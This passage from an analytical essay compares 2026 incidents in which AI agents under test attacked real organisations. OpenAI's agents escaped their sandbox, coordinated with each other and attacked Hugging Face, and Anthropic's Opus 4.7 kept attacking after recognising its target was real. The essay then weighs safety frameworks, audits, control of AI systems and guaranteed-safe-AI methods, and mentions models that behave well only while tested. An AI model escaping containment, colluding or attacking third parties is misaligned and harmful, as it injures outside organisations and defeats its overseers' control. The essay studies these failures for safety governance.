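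A shared testing contractor is a weaker explanation. The contractor Irregular provided the environments in all three of Anthropic's incidents, so one misunderstanding may account for all of them. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from OpenAI's own infrastructure, so the contractor can't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic had similar problems. It could help explain Meta's incident if Meta used the same one.

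Competitive pressure would also explain why companies with different cultures failed in similar ways. People have also left Anthropic, the more cautious company, in protest. Mrinank Sharma, whose research had found sycophancy in several companies' chatbots, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). At least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that week.

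However, neither company's report describes a deadline that made anyone skip a check. The most obvious similarity, testing without the usual safeguards, has an innocent explanation, because developers need to know what a model can do without them. Haste is more likely to explain a failure to verify the sandbox or read the transcripts. In the Thiokol case, investigators had memos and testimony about the pressure to launch, but comparable evidence about these tests would have to come from inside the companies.

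*Unequal disclosure* makes the comparison less reliable. Within two days of starting its review, Anthropic found incidents going back to April. Neither of the two affected organisations it could reach had detected the intrusion, so without the review the incidents might have remained unknown. A developer that never searches its transcripts may appear to have a better record than one that does. The law firm Lowenstein cautions that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". METR's dozens of other cases make a pattern more likely, but they don't show which company has the worst record.

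Dividing incidents by test runs wouldn't solve this. Anthropic had incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, while about 700 of OpenAI's tens of thousands of agents were attackers. Those 700 recruited and influenced each other, so they are closer to one large incident than to 700 separate ones. The two companies also counted different kinds of test.

Of the four explanations, similar models and unequal disclosure therefore have the best support. The companies' reports suggest another explanation, that both had treated tests as safer than products. Anthropic writes that a test containing only fictional targets may appear low-risk, and that developers need to change this way of thinking. OpenAI had given its customers protections that it left out of its own tests. If this assumption was common across the industry, it was part of a professional culture, like the opinions about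 inheritance that the designers of Go and Rust shared.

A comparison between companies can't measure the influence of a belief they all hold, just as the Vista study couldn't measure the effect of habits common to all of Microsoft. The incidents are evidence that Anthropic's more cautious reputation wasn't enough to protect it, but they don't show that culture had little effect.

### Differences between the companies

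OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated environment, while Anthropic's used a connection that people had left open by mistake. Anthropic therefore describes its case as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That description seems fair for the runs in which Claude had good reason to think its targets were fictional. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued its attack after recognising that the target company was real.

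The companies also differed in what their staff knew. People at OpenAI saw warning signs in May and June and let the work continue. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the internet connection until the July review. Missing a danger calls for different fixes than accepting one, so Anthropic mainly needed to check its contractor's work and read its transcripts, whereas OpenAI also had to change how it responded to warnings.

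Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day it suspected a problem. This is the best sign of a more cautious culture, but Anthropic already knew about the attack on Hugging Face, while OpenAI's on-call staff in June had no such example. It would be fairer to compare how each company handled unexplained alerts before 21 July.

Mowshowitz, who talks to employees at both companies, thinks the difference in culture is real. He says Anthropic works hard on its safety culture and that this shows in its technical staff. But he has also met people there who expect to muddle through because they are better at operations than their rivals. The misunderstanding with Irregular was an operational mistake, so their confidence looks misplaced.

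Both companies responded with technical and organisational changes. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. It has also started building more isolated sandboxes and moved staff to security and alignment. Anthropic promised to monitor test transcripts continuously and to check its contractors more rigorously. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), Anthropic also paused training and made organisational changes.

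It is too early to say whether these changes work. Robinson's essay cites a later incident at OpenAI in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the time he left, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between the dismissals and his resignation. Even if the dismissals were justified, they could make other employees more hesitant to report problems.

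Anthropic said in July that it was discussing an outside review in which METR would have access to all the transcripts. OpenAI had given METR a large selection of transcripts from one week. If both companies let the same investigators read the models' transcripts and the staff's messages about each alert, outsiders could compare how quickly each company's staff recognised a danger and who had the authority to stop the test.

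## Safety frameworks and outside audits: can rules make up for culture?

Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Congressional staff investigated for 18 months and obtained about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. They read Boeing's internal messages to learn how its staff had handled signs of danger, and found that the FAA had left too much of its checking to Boeing's own employees. AI developers check themselves even more, so the Boeing case is a useful precedent.

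### From a sales goal to two crashes

According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing was under tremendous financial pressure to compete with the Airbus A320neo. It updated the 737, a 1960s design, with larger engines in a different position. These changes made the aircraft less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down.

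Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training for MAX pilots. In 2013, an engineer proposed a computed airspeed reading to compare with the measured one. Managers rejected it because of the cost and because it might have led to simulator training. A few months later, employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes, if they emphasised that it was a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact".

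The training goal probably did more to hide the MAX's most notorious design weakness than to cause it, since it gave Boeing a reason to make MCAS sound minor. The plane had two sensors that measured the angle at which it met the air, but MCAS acted on a reading from only one. The Committee attributes this to faulty assumptions. Boeing also expected pilots to cope with any malfunction, despite a 2012 simulator test in which one of its own pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds.

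The last step was approval, where the FAA lets some Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, act on its behalf. One of them agreed to the plan for describing MCAS. In 2015, a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016, a representative raised concerns about repeated activations but didn't pass them on to the FAA. The Committee found no evidence that any of the four representatives who knew about the 10-second test had told the FAA. In March 2016, managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign.

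In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew which switches would stop it. The captain didn't mention the switches in the log. The next day, MCAS pushed the same aircraft's nose down more than 20 times while a new crew tried to counter it, and the aircraft crashed into the sea.

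If MCAS had compared both sensors, it could have switched itself off when they disagreed, regardless of Boeing's culture. David Robinson, who left OpenAI, wants AI companies to copy aviation's redundancy, a practice Boeing failed to follow with MCAS.

The organisational causes included the incentive of competition with Airbus and a structural fault, because the representatives acted for the FAA but worked for Boeing. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The Committee also describes a "culture of concealment". The best evidence is that Boeing kept delivering aircraft when it knew that the alert for disagreeing sensors didn't work on most of them.

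Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the Committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the minutes and test results are Boeing's own. A more serious limitation is that the MAX is one failure, so it is evidence of how self-certification can fail but not of how often it does. Flying had become much safer over the previous two decades, while Boeing and the FAA were already working closely together.

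### The rules AI developers write for themselves

The government at least writes the standards for aircraft, whereas frontier AI developers write their own. They set these out in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangers they test for and what they will do when they find them. Many companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that twelve had done so and six others had not.

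A good framework consists largely of if-then rules. For example, if tests show that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the company must have safeguards that reliably block such help. If it lacks them, it should pause until they are in place. The company chooses the threshold, runs the tests and judges the safeguards.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

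There is a reasonable argument for this exception. Suppose a company pauses for six months while a rival one month behind continues. The rival's equally dangerous model arrives only about a month later than the company's would have, and the company has lost influence over what happens next. If the company were a year ahead, the same pause would delay the danger and the company would keep its lead. But companies at the frontier seldom have a large lead, so the promise now applies mainly in rare circumstances. If every company reasons this way, none will pause, even if all would prefer a general pause.

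We can't tell from the wording whether Anthropic's culture changed, because a cautious company that feared its rivals would write the same exception as a company looking for an excuse. Other developers loosened their promises too. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how little risk a model adds to that from competitors' models, and xAI changed "would" to "may" in several commitments. Because these companies have such different reputations, competition is a more likely cause than any one company's culture. Culture may still have affected how they made the changes. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic published extensive reasoning for its change, but they found no clear justification for the changes at the other two.

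A company may also loosen a rule because it has learned that the rule was badly designed, but that explanation is hard to believe for one change at xAI. The company's draft framework set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyberattacks. xAI left the thresholds out of the final framework, which it published in August.

### What twelve frameworks promise

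Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI compared the twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. They turned established practices into 65 criteria and scored each framework from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. Two researchers scored the frameworks and two more reviewed the scores. Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. Anthropic's score is for its 2025 policy, before the company removed the promise to pause.

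A company that copied the best passage on each criterion from its competitors would have scored 54%. On governance, the median score was 20%, and this hypothetical company would have scored 75%. On risk analysis, the corresponding scores were 17% and 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good governance practices already exist but companies haven't adopted them, while good methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet. That is plausible, although choosing the highest of twelve scores on each criterion also picks out any that the graders set too high.

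Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on risk culture. The higher scores show what this criterion measures:

- NVIDIA got 75% for promising to make attention to risk part of engineers' daily work and to hold regular safety drills.
- Anthropic got 50% for compulsory training in information security.
- xAI got 50% for saying that it might survey employees about important future developments in AI.

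Yet xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite promising to share its test results. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they grade documents, not conduct. A low score may mean that a company has a poor safety culture, or only that its policy on weapons and cyberattacks doesn't describe its culture. Rankings also change when graders consider more than the frameworks. Meta scored 21% here and Google DeepMind 20%, but AI Lab Watch, which also looks at other evidence, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

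The finding about risk culture therefore suggests that most companies have avoided commitments about culture that outsiders could hold them to. It is only weak evidence about how employees behave.

### What each remedy would change

Most proposed remedies act on structure or incentives, and they could affect culture only indirectly.

| Measure | Acts mainly on | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Protected reporting by staff | Structure, and culture if people use it | In the frameworks of Anthropic (2025 version), G42, Microsoft and xAI |
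| Safety staff who can stop a release | Structure | Partly in place at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Outside evaluators inside companies | Structure | Promised by Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026 |
| Fines | Incentives | In California law, up to $1 million per violation |
| White House accord | Structure | Signed by six companies on 29 September 2026; voluntary |

Anthropic's 2025 policy promised staff protection from retaliation and let them report violations anonymously to its Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the board if the complaint was about that officer. But a report achieves little if nobody with authority acts on it. Ed Pierson, a supervisor at the factory that built the 737 MAX, wrote to its general manager in June 2018 that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing aircraft. When they met, Pierson, who couldn't stop the production line himself, said that the military would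 stop production over such problems. According to Pierson, the manager replied that the military isn't a profit-making organisation.

The power to stop releases would address this, but companies have often left that power incomplete. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can decide without it, and the board can reverse their decision. Anthropic's officer approves decisions to train or release models, but Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officer's job is to make those decisions or to challenge the people who do. The officer would be a weaker check on releases if they shared responsibility for the launch date.

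Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to it. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Boeing's representatives were also on site, so presence isn't enough. Who employs the evaluators and whether they can publish their findings also matter. None of the twelve frameworks contained a promise to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

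California's law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. This matters because the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was an internal one. But the fines are for breaking the company's own framework, so the law may encourage companies to write that they "may" test a model instead of promising to test it every three months. Regulators could avoid this by setting the minimum content themselves. The EU partly does this through a code of practice, whose signatories must submit frameworks that meet specified criteria.

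The White House accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The measures are sensible structural changes, but nobody can enforce the accord in court, so a company that ignored it would risk only its reputation. The Seoul promises had the same weakness, and six companies failed to publish even a document.

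### How an auditor could examine culture

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, and many co-authors argue that independent auditors should examine whole companies as well as their models. They point out that a company can pass a test of its best-known product while running a riskier model internally. They propose four levels of audit, each requiring more access to the company and less trust in it than the one before.

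| Level | Length | How the auditor studies the organisation | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Reads documents and interviews key staff about who reports to whom | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Reads records of decisions and past incidents; asks staff in several departments how they really make decisions | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | Reads internal messages about safety, follows major decisions as people make them, and assesses safety culture across departments | Several million dollars a year |
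| 4 | Continuous | Adds unannounced inspections, several independent teams and rewards for whistleblowers | Several million dollars a year |

OpenAI's alert of 27 June 2026, when on-call staff let a test continue although they knew agents were using a message board, shows how the levels differ. A level 1 auditor would read the company's rules for handling alerts. A level 2 auditor could sample past alerts, compare what staff did with what the rules required, and ask the people involved to explain any differences. A level 3 auditor could also read the messages staff sent each other before anyone knew how the test would end.

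Sampling works well for studying culture because shared habits show up repeatedly. If staff mishandle one alert in 20, a random sample of 40 has an 87% chance of including at least one mishandled alert. If they mishandle one in 500, the same sample has only an 8% chance of including one. A level 2 audit could therefore detect a careless organisation fairly reliably but still miss a single decision that leads to disaster.

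Staff who have come to accept a danger won't report it in interviews, just as they won't in safety questionnaires. Comparing their actions with a written rule partly solves this, because the auditor can see departures that staff no longer notice. The rule has to be specific, though, because an auditor can't identify a departure from a policy that says the company will respond "as appropriate".

These audits are also still mostly a proposal. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be possible by mid-year. They thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. They found that existing outside assessments rarely covered safety culture. Even METR and Redwood Research spent only six days at OpenAI, less than a typical level 1 audit would take.

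Payment is another problem. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so AI auditors could easily become dependent in the same way. At level 3, the proposal requires someone other than the audited company to pay. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that already evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could gain from more demand for audits. This is a reason to want someone to check the auditors too, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong. Brundage and colleagues recommend creating a body to do this.

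### Paperwork and care

Rules may produce paperwork instead of care. The 737 MAX supports this objection, because Boeing and the FAA suggested that its certification had complied with the regulations. The Committee accepts that some of the representatives' failures to inform the FAA broke no rule. Barkett and colleagues argue that drift towards disaster happens through rule-following, so adding rules is unlikely to be enough. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". Anthropic's 2025 policy already provided for an outside review about once a year, but it covered only "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had followed every procedure without judging whether its safeguards worked.

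The objection is much stronger against rules that require a document than against rules that change who decides. If the FAA had employed the representatives at Boeing, they could have raised the same questions without worrying about their careers there, even if nobody at Boeing cared more about safety. Such a rule can make up for some of a bad culture, provided the company can't choose, pay or overrule the new decision-maker.

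Paperwork can also be useful when outsiders read it. The 2013 minutes, written more than five years before the first crash, recorded why employees wanted to play down MCAS. An auditor with access to Boeing's decision records might have found them in time, although the important page among 600,000 is easier to recognise after an accident.

But even an independent safety officer needs a basis for decisions. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept in terms that outsiders could check. On safeguards against losing control of an AI system, OpenAI scored highest, at 30%, and nine companies scored 10% or less. An officer with a veto would often have to rely on judgement, as the testers did when they felt that something was slightly off about GPT-4o. Rules can let the officer act on such a doubt but can't specify which doubts justify a delay.

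## Guaranteed safe AI: can technical means be enough?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that developers of dangerous AI systems produce mathematical proofs that those systems keep risk below an agreed limit. Such a proof would give a safety officer a firmer basis for deciding whether to release a model. The paper argues that tests alone can't justify enough confidence, because testers may miss a fault that somebody else finds at once. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

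Proponents of guaranteed safe AI compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Modern bridges also benefit from building codes and regular inspections, so better theory is probably not the only reason fewer of them fail.

### A guarantee for an insulin pump

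To illustrate the proposal, suppose an AI model chooses each dose for a simplified insulin pump. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to lower their blood sugar, but too much insulin can kill them.

The guarantee starts with a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. For this pump, it could consist of four assumptions, with glucose in millimoles per litre:

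- The sensor is wrong by at most 0.5.
- Each unit of insulin lowers glucose by at most 3.
- While a dose is working, exercise and everything else lower glucose by at most 1.
- Each dose has stopped working before the pump gives the next one.

The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. Here, glucose must stay at 4 or above whenever a dose is working. The verifier then checks that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is correct.

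Engineers could make this easy to prove by adding a limiter to the pump. If the sensor reads *m*, the limiter cuts the AI's chosen dose to at most (*m* − 5.5)/3 units, and to nothing if *m* is 5.5 or less. The patient's true glucose is at least *m* − 0.5, so the lowest it can reach after a dose is:

(*m* − 0.5) − 1 − 3 × (*m* − 5.5)/3 = 4

At a reading of 10, for example, the limit is 1.5 units. In the worst case, glucose starts at 9.5, falls by 4.5 because of the insulin and by 1 because of exercise, and ends at exactly 4. The proof covers every possible reading, including those that no tester tried, and it holds even if nobody understands how the AI chooses doses.

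The guarantee can allow for the chance that its assumptions are false. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the world model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, the specification holds for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. A pump that gives six doses a day gives 2,190 a year. If the assumptions fail at most once in 100,000 doses, the patient has at least about a 98% chance of a year without a dangerous dose. If they fail at most once in 1,000 doses, the guaranteed chance drops to about 11%.

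For more complicated systems, each part can be more or less rigorous:

| Part | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited |
| Specification | Judges rate the system by intuition | Formal rules for particular dangers |
| Verifier | Ad hoc tests | A proof, or a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure |

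### What exists in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is a £59 million programme that began in 2024 under David Dalrymple at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy. Dalrymple hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", which checks what the AI proposes much as the limiter checks the pump's doses.

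In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why the agency had dropped its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team. General AI models had improved so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The agency moved £18 million from that plan to tools for writing and checking proofs.

Nora Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, gave a second reason for changing course. She wrote in the programme's May 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on protecting society from attacks, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's web page for the programme, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, adds that events had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. The original plan therefore ran into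 trouble partly because of what companies and governments did, even though the technology it relied on improved faster than expected.

Engineers have already proved some important software correct. An earlier American military programme put such software, including the core of an operating system, into real vehicles. The software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even in a manned helicopter. But the work required for a proof grows steeply with the size of the software, and Ammann hopes AI can do most of it. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a firewall to protect power grids and water systems.

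In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, a physicist and one of the 2024 paper's co-authors, described a neural network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool turned what it had learned into ordinary code, and the researchers proved that this code adds any numbers correctly. Tegmark called it a toy example. Nobody has given a comparable guarantee for a general-purpose chatbot or agent.

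### Can anyone model the world well enough?

The main technical objection concerns the world model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of formal rules. Even with such rules, engineers would rarely have accurate enough data about a real situation to prove much about it. Zac Hatfield-Dodds said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that one proposed guarantee about biology would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

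Agustín Martínez Suñe replied to Dickson that the approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero. He and other supporters accept specifications that allow a stated probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues add that any safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can plan reliably enough to threaten humanity, people should be able to build world models that are accurate enough.

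This last argument is doubtful, because finding one way to cause harm takes less knowledge than ruling out every way. An AI system could therefore know enough to cause harm long before anyone knew enough to prove that it wouldn't.

Engineers can allow for what they don't know by assuming a wider range of possibilities, but this makes the system less useful. Suppose doctors aren't sure that a unit of insulin lowers every patient's glucose by at most 3, so the engineers assume it could be as much as 9. At a reading of 10, the limiter then allows 0.5 units instead of 1.5. If they assume no limit on the drop, the only dose they can prove safe is zero.

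People's behaviour is even harder to model than their blood sugar. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a set of things a person might do, without giving probabilities, and proving that the system is safe for all of them. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, asked how anyone could do this for an AI system that might manipulate people. A realistic set will include a person doing something terrible after reading a harmless message, so no chatbot could be proved safe unless the specification also defined which harms count as the chatbot's fault.

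Some critics think it is impossible in principle to prove AI systems safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Cambridge research centre CSER, challenges popular accounts of a paper that made this argument using the theory of computation. That theory rules out a procedure that gives the right answer for every possible program. Engineers need an answer only for the programs they want to use, and they can reject any they can't prove safe. A result by Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, suggests that this approach could limit capability, because under their strict definitions no system can be accurate, trusted and always at least as capable as people.

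The verifier is the most promising of the three parts because proofs are easier to check than to find. Finding a proof can take experts years, but a few hundred lines of code can check it, so people could use an untrustworthy AI system to search for proofs without having to trust the system. The verifier is especially promising for software, where engineers can often state exactly what a program should do.

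Another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* objected that monitoring a system in use would be pointless if its developers had a guarantee. But the guarantee depends on the world model, and monitoring can reveal when that model is wrong. If the patient's glucose falls by 5 after one unit of insulin, the pump should stop and alert someone, even if the proof is sound.

### Who writes the specification and keeps it current?

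A pump that never gives any insulin satisfies the specification, and would soon kill the patient. The specification therefore also needs an upper limit on glucose. But the more strictly the pump avoids low glucose, the more time the patient spends with high glucose, which damages the eyes and kidneys over the years. Somebody has to decide how much of one risk to accept to reduce the other, and mathematics can't settle that. Dalrymple and colleagues want societies to set such limits by collective deliberation. ARIA's programme includes research on how people with different attitudes to risk could agree on them.

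Somebody also has to judge whether the world model is adequate. The pulse oximeter, a clip that measures oxygen in the blood, shows how experts can misjudge this. Kroll and colleagues report that most of these devices are far less accurate on darker skin, but earlier researchers had considered the error acceptable. The US regulator did not issue a formal alert until 2021. If the pump's engineers had tested its sensor on too few kinds of patient, their limit of 0.5 on its error could be wrong in the same way, and the verifier would not detect the mistake.

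Maintenance is another human task. Suppose a software update lets the pump give doses every hour, but each dose still works for four hours. Several doses of 1.5 units could then act at once and lower glucose far below 4. Every line of the proof would still be correct, but it would describe the old pump. Ammann writes that people who didn't produce a proof need good reason to believe that it describes the system in front of them. Boeing made a similar mistake, though no proof was involved, when it cited a system's record in a tanker aircraft as evidence for a different version in the 737 MAX.

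Finally, companies have to use the method. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a company that did this instead of building generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. Tegmark's answer is for governments to ban artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety limits, just as they ban the sale of drugs that lack them. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that technical solutions are not enough unless people adopt them worldwide.

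The guarantee still makes these human tasks easier. A regulator can read the pump's four assumptions in a minute and ask a doctor about each, but nobody can do that with the billions of numbers inside a neural network. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so people need to audit these most carefully. But for a power grid, the assumptions might fill thousands of pages, and auditors could overlook the one that matters.

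### Safe components in unsafe systems

Kroll and colleagues argue that a component can meet its specification without making the system around it safe. The Chernobyl disaster depended on interactions between parts that were working as their designers expected, and investigators didn't trace it to a single failed component. The operators insisted that they had followed established procedures. More recently, a badly formatted update to a popular security program shut down computers around the world that the program was meant to protect, disrupting transport and financial markets.

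This is a strong objection to verifying an AI model by itself, but Dalrymple and colleagues propose more than that. They want the guarantee to cover the AI together with its hardware and software, and the world model to include every effect relevant to safety. If engineers could do this, they would already have taken the interactions into account. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether anyone can list those interactions in advance. A good list seems possible for a pump with one patient, but not yet for an AI agent with internet access.

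Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, make a different argument, mainly about misuse. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and include a link to click. The email is harmless, and the danger is in the linked web page, which is never shown to the AI model that wrote the email. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences to be outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of dangerous websites.

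They allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They also say their argument applies less strongly to accidents than to misuse. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, so general statements that exclude either are unhelpful.

The rise of agents supports this reply. An agent that writes the email, builds the web page and collects the stolen passwords has enough information to identify the crime, so it could be trained to refuse. A determined criminal could still divide the work among several agents so that none has enough information to refuse. But models attacked Hugging Face without a criminal behind them, and better-behaved models would not have done so.

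### Having to stop

A company that adopts guaranteed safe AI also has to be able to stop, because its engineers may fail to find a proof, or an auditor may discover just before a launch that an assumption is false. Other alignment plans depend on the same ability. One popular plan is to use today's AI systems to help align slightly stronger ones, then repeat the process. At every step, the company has to judge whether the next system is safe to run, and pause until it is.

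Even if such a plan is technically sound, several things make it hard to carry out:

- The signs that it is time to stop may be subtle, and people are slow to notice signs that would ruin their plans.
- A pause leaves hundreds of people without their usual work. They may fear for their jobs and press managers to restart.
- Researchers who think the danger is exaggerated can take their skills to a less careful company.
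- Staff who have seen pointless safety rules may treat useful ones as more of the same and look for ways round them.

A company has to build the necessary habits before it needs them. Genesis Health System, which serves five hospitals in Iowa, reported a large fall in serious safety events, but this took about eight years of changes to management and culture. Hospitals also find out quickly when a patient has been harmed, whereas an AI company may get no such feedback until a disaster.

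Software companies have a practice that makes it easier to halt releases. Kroll and colleagues describe how reliability teams at large technology companies agree with managers in advance on how much downtime is acceptable. If a service exceeds this "error budget", new features have to wait. Managers can usually overrule the team, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review afterwards. An AI company could similarly decide, months before a launch, that it won't release a system without a valid proof. But error budgets work partly because unreliable services lose customers. Kroll and colleagues think that where safety conflicts with a company's interests even in the long run, the pressure to be safe has to come from outside the company.

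### Careful organisations without a method

Good management, in turn, can't make up for missing technical means. Before insulin became available in 1922, doctors could prolong the life of a child with type 1 diabetes for a while with a near-starvation diet. Their care and discipline affected how long the child lived, but even the best-run hospital in the world could not save the child.

The companies that build advanced AI may be in a similar position. Dalrymple and colleagues note that extensive research has produced no convincing solution to alignment, which suggests to them that the technical problem is fundamentally hard. David Robinson, the former OpenAI employee, also considers it an unsolved scientific problem. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, complains that many proposals for regulating AI do not confront the technical realities of making powerful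 systems safely. A law can require every developer to have adequate safeguards, but if nobody knows how to build them, a careful company can comply only by not running the system.

High-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers, can sometimes make up for unreliable technology by managing its weaknesses, according to research that Kroll and colleagues cite. But their staff can manage only the weaknesses they know about. Thiokol's engineers could examine burnt O-rings, whereas a misaligned AI system might leave no such evidence, because it may behave well until its release if it can tell when it is being tested. Dalrymple and colleagues also cite research showing that somebody could hide a harmful behaviour in a model so that detecting it is as hard as breaking a code.

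A careful company could still limit what such a system can do by giving it no internet access and only narrow tasks. This gets harder as the system becomes more capable, and it removes much of the system's value.

### When organisation matters more, and when it doesn't

If safety requires both a working method and a company that applies it properly, and the two are independent, the chance of safety is the product of their probabilities. The numbers below are invented.

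| Method works | Company applies it properly | Chance of safety | With perfect application | With a perfect method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

In the top row, better organisation could add 0.38 to the chance of safety, while a better method could add only 0.03. In the bottom row, better organisation could add 0.08 and a better method 0.48. The company is equally competent in both rows, so the claim that organisation matters more than technical design can stop being true without any change in the company. If *p* is the probability for the method and *q* the probability for its application, perfect organisation adds *p*(1 − *q*) and a perfect method adds *q*(1 − *p*). Organisation offers the larger gain whenever *p* is greater than *q*.

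For memory faults, Rust puts companies near the top row, and the remaining problem is mostly getting them to use it. Pessimists about alignment would put advanced AI in the bottom row. Neither row includes the cost of an improvement. If raising *q* by 0.1 cost a tenth as much as raising *p* by 0.1, a company in the bottom row might still do better to start with its management.

The independence assumption is probably false. Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations often multiply the claimed failure rates of separate components and then ignore the resulting risk because it looks small. Here, dependence could make the product too low or too high.

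The table underestimates the effect of organisation if careful companies also have better methods, because it counts improvements that come from careful people as improvements in the method. Careful companies probably do have better methods, since they take more time over specifications and world models. Suppose half of all companies are careful, with *p* = 0.35 and *q* = 0.9, and the other half are careless, with *p* = 0.05 and *q* = 0.3. The averages are still 0.2 and 0.6, but the average chance of safety is 0.165 instead of 0.12. If every company became careful, it would rise to 0.315, well above the 0.2 that the table gives for perfect application.

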